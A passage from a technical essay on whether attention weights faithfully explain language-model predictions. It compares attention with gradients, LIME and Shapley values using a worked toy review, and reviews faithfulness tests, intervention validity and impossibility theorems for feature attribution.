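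$$\nabla_{x_t} f = a_t\, W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{a_t}{\sqrt{m}}\,(z_t - f)\, W_k^\top q.$$

A small change to a word affects the output through the word's value vector, which gives the first term, and through the amount of attention the word gets, which gives the second. Extra attention raises the score only if the word has more evidence than the average, so the second term includes the factor $z_t - f$. This factor, which is zero for "waste", also appeared in the formula for deletion with rescaling.

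Both terms contain $a_t$, which explains some of the correlation between gradients and attention. If we hold the attention weights fixed, as Jain and Wallace did, only the first term remains, and in a single head gradients and attention must rank the words identically. Such a network would pass the consistency test automatically. Lopardo and colleagues caution that the relationship may not hold for deeper models.

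In this network, gradient × input works out as

$$x_t \cdot \nabla_{x_t} f = a_t z_t + a_t\,(z_t - f)\,e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the token's score before the softmax. The weights in the toy review could come from scores of 0, 0 and 2.08, which would give attributions of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.6. They could equally come from scores of 1, 1 and 3.08, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. The attributions would then be 0, 0.4 and 1.6. So two networks can have the same attention weights and the same output for a review and still get different attributions.

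LIME takes more steps. It picks a random number of distinct words, replaces them with an "unknown" token and records the output. After doing this many times, it fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The coefficients of this model are the explanation. Lopardo and colleagues find that for long texts with no repeated words, the coefficient of the word at position $t$ is approximately

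$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(a_t z_t - a_t^{\text{unk}} z_t^{\text{unk}}\right).$$

Here $z_t^{\text{unk}}$ is the evidence that the unknown token would carry at that position, and $a_t^{\text{unk}}$ is the attention the position would get if every word were unknown. If the unknown token carries no evidence, the words rank as they do under deletion without rescaling. If it carries some, a word's coefficient can change sign. Using the toy review only to illustrate the formula, suppose the unknown token has evidence of 1 and an attention weight of one third at each position. The coefficients are then −0.35, −0.05 and 1.9, so "slow" and "dull" both appear to count against "negative". Lopardo and colleagues therefore advise choosing the replacement token carefully.

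The formula appears to omit the attention that a word takes from the others, an effect of the same size as the ones it includes. Suppose every token, including the unknown one, carries the same evidence. The output then stays the same whatever LIME replaces, so all the coefficients must be zero. But the formula gives non-zero coefficients wherever a word attracts more or less attention than the unknown token would. Including the missing effect would replace each $z$ in the formula with its difference from $f$, so the omission matters least when the score $f$ is close to zero. That may be why the formula matched LIME's output well on a 99-token film review.

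The same omission affects one of their arguments for LIME. They count it as an advantage that LIME gives no credit to a word with no evidence, however much attention the word receives. But such a word can still change the output. If "waste" had no evidence and kept its weight of 0.8, the review would score 0.4, and deleting "waste" and rescaling the remaining weights would raise the score to 2.0.

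Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights, mainly because they take the output layer into account and can show that a word counts against the prediction. In one of their examples, every method marks "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient × input show that it counts against a positive verdict. Average and maximum attention over the heads both rank "popular" highest. This is a strong argument if the goal is to explain the output. The formulas also show that "the gradient" and "LIME" each depend on choices, such as whether to let the weights vary and which token to use as a replacement.

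Lopardo and colleagues derive no formulas for deeper networks and offer little evidence about them. They trained a classifier with six layers of six heads each and compared LIME's coefficients with the first layer's average attention on one negative review. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 with the absolute values of LIME's coefficients.

### Same heatmap, different verdict

A test of faithfulness depends on similar choices. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the explanation fixed and measured how much the result changed when they varied the way of removing words.

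Their test keeps the top 20% of tokens according to an explanation and removes the rest. It then calculates how much of the original prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive" and an empty input a score of 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. That number is hard to interpret by itself because any two words might have scored as high, so Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an explanation that beats 46 of the 50 has a win rate of 92%. They call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60% and "anti-faithful"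 if it is below 50%.

They removed words in two ways. Deletion takes them out, which leaves an unnaturally short text. Retrieval infill replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that indicate a label. In the example, infill reduces retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

The toy review shows how this can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose an explanation may keep only one word. Attention keeps "waste", and effective attention keeps "dull". If we delete the other words, the remaining word gets all the attention, and "slow", "dull" and "waste" score 1, 3 and 2. If we replace the other words with ones that carry no evidence but receive the same attention, the scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 1.6. A word's win rate is how often it outscores a word picked at random from the three, with ties not counted as wins. "Waste" therefore has a win rate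 of 33% under deletion and 67% under replacement, while "dull" has 67% and 33%.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets, with 500 texts for each. They averaged attention over all layers and heads. These are some of the win rates for attention:

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
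| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews (IMDB) | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, short film reviews (SST-2) | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Mistral, news topics (AG News) | 51.7% | 42.7% |

In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching between deletion and infill moved attention's win rate across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. Infill usually gave higher win rates on long reviews, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long text damages it badly. The switch can also change which method scores higher. On e-SNLI, attention in Llama 3.2 did slightly better than gradients under deletion (86.4% to 83.7%) but far worse under infill (42.6% to 83.4%).

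Results also depend on other details of the test. With GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the win rate for gradients was 14.7%, 24.0% or 68.6%, depending on how the task was worded in the prompt. In a smaller run on SST-2, replacing words with an unknown token instead of deleting them lowered the win rate for GPT-2's attention from 59.8% to 12.9%. Basu and Chakraborty excluded such replacements from the main comparison because they make models like GPT-2 produce degenerate outputs. The exclusion may well be right, but it is a judgement about which tests to count, and the result depends heavily on it.

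Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English settings had a win rate below 50%, meaning the explanation did worse than random words. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. One gradient explanation included "a" but none of the adjectives in "gorgeous, witty, seductive". A test without a random baseline would not have revealed this. But nine of the 18 win rates lie between 45% and 50%, and the paper's confidence intervals for other settings extend up to 5.5 points either way, so some of these explanations may be no worse than chance.

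From these results, Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness itself depends on how one removes words. One could equally say the two procedures measure different properties. Deletion tests whether the model can reach its prediction from the highlighted words alone, and infill tests whether it can do so when unrelated words surround them. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both and trusting a result more when they agree. This is sounder than looking for agreement between attribution methods, because each procedure has its own random baseline. But both procedures keep the highlighted words, so neither shows what happens when those words are removed, which was Serrano and Smith's question.

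Human judgement did not help to choose between the results. For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the top tokens overlapped with the words that people had highlighted in e-SNLI. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04 in size for both attention and gradients, so checking a heatmap against human intuition would have given little indication of whether it passed the test for these models. The samples, of about 350 to 490 texts, were too small to rule out correlations weaker than about 0.14, and all came from one dataset.

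## Which changes to a model count as a fair test

Most definitions of explanation concern what a model's output would have been if something had been different, so they rely on some change to the model or its input. Basu and Chakraborty changed only the text that a model receives. Other tests overwrite the attention weights of a trained network, or train a new network to work with different weights. Researchers disagree about which changes are fair, since a drastic one may produce a different model from the one they wanted to explain.

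### Is it still the same model?

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), Ju, Zhang and colleagues list Jain and Wallace's work among several attempts to discredit an explanation method by replacing the model under study. An earlier version, which Bibal and colleagues quote, stated more bluntly that a network with manipulated attention weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

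The other attempts on the list are deliberate deceptions. Slack and colleagues (2020) built a system that detects altered inputs and sends them to an unrelated model. Leave-one-out scores would then describe the unrelated model, which has no influence on ordinary predictions. Wang and colleagues (2020) added a component that never affects the prediction but has very large gradients at chosen tokens. Ju and colleagues reply that these tricks fail once the user knows how the system is built.

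Jain and Wallace kept every parameter of the network and overwrote only the attention weights, for one text at a time. The complaint about replacing the model fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary better, because it is a separate network with its own encoder. Overwriting the attention weights of a frozen network keeps the model but puts it in a state that training may never have produced. Retraining avoids this problem but produces a different model.

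The argument for using a frozen network is that changing one component and leaving everything else alone tests directly what that component does. To find out whether a valve controls the flow of water, one turns the valve, perhaps further than it would ever turn in normal operation. Retraining the network, like rebuilding the machine around another valve setting, would answer a different question.

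This argument holds for some claims but not others. Changing the toy review's weights to 0.5, 0.5 and 0 is a fair test of whether its score depended on having the original weights, and the score stays at 2.0. But the result is a poor guide to how the network would treat another review, because the attention layer may never produce such weights.

It also matters whether the output changes, because the unfamiliarity of a test is more likely to explain a changed output than an unchanged one. Ju and colleagues rely on an unchanged output themselves. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, with 65.7% accuracy, and then replaced every question with an empty string. The network kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. Although it had trained only with questions present, this is good evidence that it often didn't need them. Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights also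 changed the output little, so the objection that those weights were unnatural is fairly weak. The objection is stronger against their adversarial search, which looked specifically for weights that would leave the output unchanged.

Deleting words leaves the network untouched, but Ju and colleagues object to the way researchers use it to rank explanation methods. Deleting one word and measuring the change is itself an explanation method, namely leave-one-out. A deletion test therefore measures how closely another method resembles leave-one-out. To demonstrate this, they compared leave-one-out with two other methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. Marg averages over likely replacements for a word, and HEDGE pads out the *other* words to see how firmly the remaining ones support the prediction. Higher scores are better in each column:

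| Method | Delete the important words | Replace the important words | Pad out the unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles its own procedure. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to compare methods, which goes too far. Someone who cares about deletion in particular can still learn from the first column which method best predicts its effects, though not which method is most faithful in general.

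Even a small change to the text can alter how a network reaches its prediction. Ju and colleagues trained a classifier whose first part selects some of the words and whose second part makes a prediction from only those. They replaced up to 10% of the words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, looking for versions that kept the prediction but changed the selection. They found a version in which the network selected entirely different words for 31.8% of the sentences, and for 50.5% when they replaced up to 20% of the words. An explanation that changes between two similar sentences may therefore reflect a real difference in how the network reached its prediction.

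One can also change the training data. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022) modifies datasets so that researchers know the correct attribution in advance, and finds several deficiencies in saliency maps, rationales and attention. This method provides the ground truth that other tests lack, but only for networks trained on the modified data.

### Why altering attention matters more in some tasks

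Vashishth and colleagues compared frozen and retrained networks across several tasks. The table shows how much performance changed when they made all the attention weights equal or shuffled them, in recurrent networks with additive attention. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is scored in BLEU.

| Task (dataset) | Normal score | Equal weights, retrained | Equal weights, frozen | Shuffled weights, frozen |
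|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST) | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Review ratings (Yelp) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| News topics (AG News) | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Question answering (CNN) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

They explain the gap between the first four rows and the rest by arguing that attention over a single text is only a gate. The gated units they have in mind compute

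$$h(X) = f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X)),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If $f$ leaves the vectors unchanged, $g$ computes the attention scores and a softmax replaces $\sigma$, the result is attention. The reduction fails when there is a second text, because the scores then depend on that text too.

Attention weights could still explain a prediction even if attention is a gate. A gate that shuts out a word's vector affects the output, and knowing which gates were open is useful. Attention in the toy review fits their description of a gate, yet "waste" still supplied 1.6 of the score of 2.0.

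The IMDB and Yelp rows also show why retraining and freezing give different answers. On IMDB, a network trained with equal attention weights did almost as well as the original, so attention is hardly necessary for the task. But the frozen network, which had been trained with ordinary attention, lost 6.3 points when its attention weights were made equal, so it did rely on them to some extent. Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform baseline corresponds to the retrained column, so it would not have revealed this reliance.

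The large losses on SNLI occur because making the attention weights equal hides the second sentence from the classifier. In these networks, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence affects that average only through the weights. With equal weights, accuracy fell to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. This shows that the weights carried essential information, but not that a heatmap of them identifies the words responsible. A fairer comparison would give the classifier the second sentence directly and then alter the weights.

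The translation result is better evidence that attention does something necessary for the task. Even after retraining, the network lost a third of its score when it had to use the same average of the source sentence for every word it produced.

The division by task does not hold for transformers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers of BERT and of a translation transformer, performance fell substantially in all three kinds of task, including classification of a single text. Each token in a transformer has its own query, so attention no longer reduces to a gate.

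A definition for all tasks can't use a large drop in performance as its test for whether attention explains a model, because the same change mixes less relevant words into the average on IMDB but removes half the input on SNLI. The definition would have to specify what information a change removes and how other information can still reach the output. It would also have to allow attention to explain one network and not another.

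### Moving attention in language models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya applied the frozen-network approach to GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two sizes of LLaMA-3.2. They present the study as an advance on correlational work because they check that attention has shifted before testing whether the model's behaviour changes as a result.

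One experiment tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model retain context by attracting attention. It added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every such token before the softmax, in all layers and heads. At the strongest setting, $\delta = 2$, the average weight on these tokens at a distance of five positions rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA 1B. These increases of 16% and 24% are relative to the original weights, not shares of all attention.

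The increases are surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. In a head that gives these tokens a share $s$ of its attention, each one's weight should grow by a factor of

$$\frac{e^2}{1 + (e^2 - 1)\,s},$$

which is about 2.5 if $s$ is 30%. OPT's starting value of 0.0113 also matches its average over *all* tokens at that distance in another of their experiments, so the figure may include tokens that received no boost.

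Dangal and Shakya found no significant improvement in GPT-2 or LLaMA 1B. LLaMA 3B got worse by up to 5.03 percentage points, though they ran it with only two random seeds. OPT improved by up to 2.82 points at short distances and worsened by up to 1.53 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. They conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive".

The outcome measure makes this conclusion doubtful. The paper reports the results as changes in "degradation", which it defines as the percentage by which attention declines with distance, and it names no other outcome for this experiment. If that definition applies here, the experiment measured how attention responded to a change in attention, and the results don't show whether the models' predictions changed. The paper also acknowledges that the shift was verified at only five positions, while many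 of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90.

Dangal and Shakya's other experiments do measure predictions. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, inserting commas at clause boundaries lowered the probability of a target word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for content words inserted at random places. They infer that function tokens matter through the information in their vectors, because a comma adds a new vector, whereas extra attention only draws more on vectors that are already fixed. But the vectors are not fixed in a network with many layers, since changing attention in the first layer affects the vectors in every layer above it. They also concede that the inserted tokens differed in both type and position, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

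They also placed a fact about an invented name among three similar facts and checked whether the model ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen by chance about 25% of the time.

| Model | Attention lost by 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

OPT lost less attention than LLaMA, so one would expect it to do better if losing attention hurts performance. Dangal and Shakya say one would expect the opposite. Both models scored about 36% at 10 tokens and did better at 80, even though attention falls with distance. This is a better argument for their view, but changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

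The study shows that such an experiment requires a verified change in attention at the distances that matter and a separate measure of the model's predictions. It covers only base models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and averaging over heads could hide a few that matter a great deal.

### Tokens that draw attention but carry little content

Language models often give the first few tokens of a text a disproportionate amount of attention, whatever those tokens mean. Xiao and colleagues (2023) called this the attention sink. Dangal and Shakya encountered it by accident. At a distance of exactly 100 tokens, average attention jumped to 3.7 times its five-token level in LLaMA 1B and 2.6 times in OPT. They attribute the jump to their sampling, which they say landed on the start of the text, and they excluded that distance from the analysis.

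Whether a sink counts as important depends on the change used to test it. Suppose the toy review begins with a start token that carries no evidence and gets 0.9 of the attention. The three words share the remaining 0.1 in their old proportions, so the score is 0.2. If we block the start token and leave the other weights alone, the score stays at 0.2. If we also scale up the other weights to sum to 1, the score rises to 2.0. The start token adds nothing to the score directly, but the attention it takes reduces how much the three words contribute.

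A heatmap that shows the start token in deep red is therefore misleading about where the evidence is, although the token affects the output. Sinks also complicate experiments that move attention. Moving attention from one word to another changes the mix of evidence, but moving it from a sink to a word also changes how much evidence gets through. Dangal and Shakya mention that sinks may have absorbed the bias they added at long distances.

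### Only changes the model was trained to handle

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from August 2026, proposes a definition that restricts which changes count. A team of nine at Guide Labs, including Andreas Madsen and Julius Adebayo, wrote the paper and built a language model, Steerling-8B, to satisfy the definition. The team therefore has an interest in a standard that ordinary models fail.

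An attribution is faithful under this definition relative to a particular model, a family of interventions $\mathcal{I}$ and a tolerance $\xi$. It has to meet two conditions:

- Agreement: the attribution's scores predict the effect of the interventions in $\mathcal{I}$ to within $\xi$. If $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the score of the output token and $\hat\Delta\ell$ the predicted change, then $|\Delta\ell - \hat\Delta\ell| \le \xi$.
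- Validity: the model's training included the altered states, or explicitly regularised the model for them.

For input tokens, the importance of token $i$ is the fall in the output score when a mask replaces it:

$$\alpha_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Steerling-8B learns by reconstructing texts in which random tokens are masked, so masked text is ordinary input for it. A model that learns only to predict the next token is normally trained without masked tokens.

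The validity requirement addresses the objection that removing words produces strange inputs, so the test measures how the model reacts to unfamiliar text. It also rules out the 2019 experiments that overwrote attention weights, unless the network was trained with altered weights. The tolerance makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted. Because the scores are signed, an attribution fails if it gets the direction of a large effect wrong.

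Training a model to handle a change can alter what the test finds. In Vashishth and colleagues' experiments on IMDB, random attention weights lowered a frozen network's accuracy by 6.4 points. A network also trained with random weights scored only 0.6 points below the original. Random weights are a valid intervention on the second network because it has learned to work without informative attention. Masking could have a similar effect, since a model trained to fill in missing words may depend less on any one word. Attributions perfectly faithful to that model could still poorly describe a model trained in the usual way.

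The validity condition also rules out tests that seem informative. Ju and colleagues' empty questions would fail it, and so would masking words in an ordinary GPT-2, no matter how well the scores predicted the results. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in a film review would arguably pass, because the result is an ordinary sentence.

Agreement is automatic when the only interventions are single masks. The score $\alpha_i$ is the measured effect of masking token $i$, so it always predicts that effect correctly. Ju and colleagues found this circularity in deletion tests, and here it is built into the definition. The fuller version of the condition requires a prediction made without running the altered text through the model, but computing $\alpha_i$ requires that run. The condition becomes demanding only when the family of interventions includes other changes, such as masking two words at once.

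The toy review shows how much the choice of family matters. Adding two words' scores in a heatmap gives a prediction of the effect of deleting both. The table gives the largest error for each of three heatmaps, listing the scores for "slow", "dull" and "waste" in that order.

| Scores | Delete one word, rescale | Delete one or two words, rescale | Delete one or two words, no rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
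| −0.11, 0.11, 0 (effect of deleting each word, with rescaling) | 0 | 0.89 | 1.81 |
| −0.56, 0.56, 0 (chosen to fit pairs as well) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 2.26 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 1.6 (weight × evidence) | 1.60 | 2.70 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.5, the first two heatmaps are both faithful for single deletions, but only the second is still faithful when pairs of deletions are included. The third is faithful only without rescaling. Attention weights cannot be judged faithful or unfaithful until someone specifies how a weight of 0.8, for example, translates into a predicted change in the score.

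The definition sets no value for the tolerance and requires no minimum range of interventions. A narrow family of interventions can hide redundancy. If either of two words is enough for the prediction, both get scores near zero, which match the small effect of masking either word alone. Masking both then causes a large drop that the scores failed to predict. No heatmap with one number per word can accurately predict the effects of masking the first word, the second word and both. A researcher who masks only single words will still call the heatmap faithful, because the failure appears only when pairs are masked.

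## Whether a formal definition could settle the dispute

Few papers about explaining AI define their goal formally. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to classify 617 such papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% formally defined what the explanations should achieve, but 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, so at least 45% claimed to evaluate it without formally defining their goal. These figures are rough, since a manual check of 25 of the language model's answers agreed with 88% of them.

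Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put definitions before new methods. Whether this would settle the dispute about attention depends on what "settle" means.

### Three meanings of "settle"

A formal definition could make the claim that attention explains predictions testable, so that both sides know what would count against it. It could let researchers determine whether attention explains a particular model's predictions. Or both sides could come to agree that the definition is the right one.

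For the toy review of "slow", "dull" and "waste", suppose we say that attention explains the score if the word with the largest weight is also the word whose deletion lowers the score most. This definition makes the claim testable. The claim is true for this review if we leave the other weights as they are after a deletion and false if we rescale them, but neither calculation shows which way of deleting a word is right.

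Mathematics can make a claim testable. It can often show whether the claim is true, at least for a network whose parameters we know, although the calculation may be too long to carry out. It can't produce agreement by itself, because a proof has to start from a definition that someone has chosen. But it can narrow the choice of definitions by showing that one contradicts itself or is too easy to meet. For example, any list of numbers is a set of Shapley values for some game, so being a Shapley value is not enough to make a score an explanation.

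### What definitions have achieved so far

Writing a definition down exposes its assumptions. After Jacovi and Goldberg stated the assumptions behind existing tests, readers could see that the two sides in 2019 disagreed partly about what must stay fixed when the attention weights change.

Formal definitions have also let researchers settle some disputes by proof. In 2019, researchers had to search for different attention weights that gave the same output. For a single head with a long enough text, one can now prove, by counting dimensions, that such weights exist. The formulas show that attention and gradients must agree in a one-layer, one-head transformer with its weights held fixed, so no experiment is needed. Formal claims can also be disproved. Kurek and colleagues gave a counterexample to a theorem about stable attention, but it is much harder to find one to the claim that weights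 "reflect importance".

Researchers can also design methods to meet a formal definition. Hu and colleagues wrote the conditions for their stable substitute for attention as quantities to minimise, so they could train a network to produce it.

One objection is that theory can wait, since deep learning produced useful methods first and its theory still lags behind. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in the quality of its predictions, while research on explanation has none. The attention dispute supports them, because Wiegreffe could later read her own plot as evidence for either side. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. About three quarters still found explanation methods at least moderately helpful, so people can evidently get some use from them without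 a definition, or believe they do.

### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods cannot guarantee correct answers to simple questions about a model. Their theorem covers methods that meet two conditions. The first is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline:

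$$\sum_j \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input, $\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, and $\mu$ is the baseline, a distribution of reference inputs that may contain only a single blank input. The other condition, linearity, says that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values, meet both conditions.

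The theorem also needs a rich enough class of models. For any behaviour near $x$ that the user might want to detect, the class must contain models that behave that way near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks qualify. The features must be continuous, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of $x$.

Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly increasing one feature would raise or lower the output, and has only the attribution to go on. Let the specificity of the user's decision rule be its lowest chance of being right about any model whose output rises, and its sensitivity the lowest chance for any model whose output falls. The theorem states that

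$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1.

Two models with one feature each show why. Let $x = 1$ and let the baseline be 0, so that by completeness the attribution is $f(1) - f(0)$. The first model is $f(x) = 2x$. The second rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 3 at $x = 0.5$, then falls through 2 at $x = 1$. Both get an attribution of 2, but a small increase in $x$ raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A rule that answers "rises" with probability $p$ when the attribution is 2 is right about the first model with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1 - p$.

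The general proof does this for any two kinds of behaviour. It fixes the behaviour near $x$, then changes the function's slope further away until the attribution takes any chosen value. Linearity extends the construction to many features, because the model can be a sum of such functions.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but these methods might still work on the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, with none containing text. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature and which way to change that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

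The theorem doesn't cover attention weights, which always add up to 1 and so are not complete. They also depend on how a network computes its output, so two networks that compute exactly the same function can have different weights. But the same kind of argument works against attention directly. These two single-layer classifiers give the toy review the same weights and the same score:

| | slow | dull | waste | Score for "negative" |
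|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in both networks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| Evidence in the original network | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Evidence in another network | 14 | 14 | −1 | 2.0 |

In the other network, "waste" counts against the verdict, and deleting it raises the score whether or not we rescale the weights. Both networks produce the same heatmap and score, so unless we assume something about how they were trained, no rule for reading the heatmap can guarantee better than chance accuracy on whether "waste" supports the verdict. Multiplying each weight by its evidence would give the answer, but that requires knowing the evidence as well as the weights.

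Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof for continuous features extends to features with more than a few possible values. That excludes words, which are either in the text or not, but the same problem can still occur with them. With rescaling, "slow" has a Shapley value of 0.11 in the toy review, but deleting it *raises* the score by 0.11. In a model where the three words simply add 0.11, 1.22 and 0.67, the Shapley values would be the same, but deleting "slow" would *lower* the score by 0.11.

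Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to define the end task precisely and then run the model repeatedly to get the answer. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to ten pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, assuming a known limit on how fast the output can change. To find out whether a verdict depends on the word "waste", a reader needs only one more run, with that word deleted.

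*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that an explanation of a single prediction carries no information about a complex model's decision function unless one also assumes that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable across nearby inputs. A formal definition of attention as explanation would need a similar assumption for a heatmap to support conclusions about other inputs.

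### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason why attribution methods disagree. They show that eight of them, including LIME, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, solve the same problem:

$$g^* = \underset{g \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Each method fits a simple model $g$, here a weighted sum of the features, to match $f$ as closely as possible near the input $x_0$. The variable $\xi$ is a random change to the input, the neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$ determines which changes are likely, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch. Plain gradients use tiny changes in every direction. Integrated gradients scale the whole input between zero and its actual value. LIME, SHAP and occlusion (a form of leave-one-out) switch features off, but give different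 weight to different combinations. The methods give different answers because they approximate the model in different neighbourhoods.

From this, Han and colleagues derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its error is at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood. This is because every simple model, by the definition of $d$, has an error of at least $d$ at some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

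In the toy review with rescaling, for example, scores of −0.11, 0.11 and 0 perfectly predicted the effect of deleting any one word, but were off by as much as 0.89 when two words were deleted. Any three scores will be off by at least 0.44 for at least one of these deletions, so $d$ is 0.44 for this set of changes.

Attention is not one of the eight methods, but the theorem also applies to it once someone specifies how the weights predict changes in the output, because the proof does not depend on where the simple model came from. One option is to use the weights to predict how the score changes when the evidence at a word changes and all the weights stay fixed. The weights predict these changes exactly. For example, if the evidence at "waste" rises by 1, the score rises by 0.8. However, the weights are a poor guide to what happens when someone deletes a word.

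The theorem counts against a single best explanation for every purpose, not against formal definitions. Han and colleagues point out that fixing the neighbourhood also fixes the best explanation. To choose among methods, they propose also testing whether each one exactly recovers a model that is itself simple. Attention fails this test when a classifier gives every word the same weight. The classifier's score is then the average of the words' evidence, but attention assigns one third to each word of the toy review whatever that evidence is.

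According to another theorem, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. The core proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which roughly means that equally good models can rank the same features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one model to the next, so it cannot be stable. Wiegreffe and Pinter met this difficulty when they retrained their diabetes classifier from different random seeds and got different heatmaps. A computer has checked the paper's proof line by line. Such a check can confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that "faithful" and "stable" mean what users want them to mean.

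### Grading faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to judge faithfulness by degree rather than with a yes-or-no verdict. They still want a formal definition, one that lets researchers say when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

The results on attention fit this proposal well, since they varied with the encoder and, for the diabetes records, even with the predicted label. A yes-or-no verdict would hide both differences.

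But a grade depends on how it is measured, and people can disagree about that as much as about a verdict. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's tests, attention's win rate against random words fell by half when they replaced the other words instead of deleting them. A grade also needs a pass mark, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer looking for bugs can tolerate misleading heatmaps more often than a judge deciding whether to release someone.

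Mathematics can help with one part of this, which is working out how good an explanation could possibly be. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines the smallest error that any explanation of complexity at most $k$ can achieve:

$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{I}_k} \mathcal{E}(f, g)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_k$ is the set of explanations within the limit and $\mathcal{E}$ measures their error. We could then grade a heatmap against this minimum rather than against zero error. In the toy review, an error of 0.44 is unavoidable with one number per word, so the scores with an error of 0.89 are about twice as far off as they need to be. This would separate the faults of a particular heatmap from the limits of heatmaps in general. However, the paper bases complexity on the length of the shortest program that computes the explanation, which nobody can calculate in general. For a real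 network, one would have to use a cruder measure, such as the number of words highlighted.

### Defining the task first

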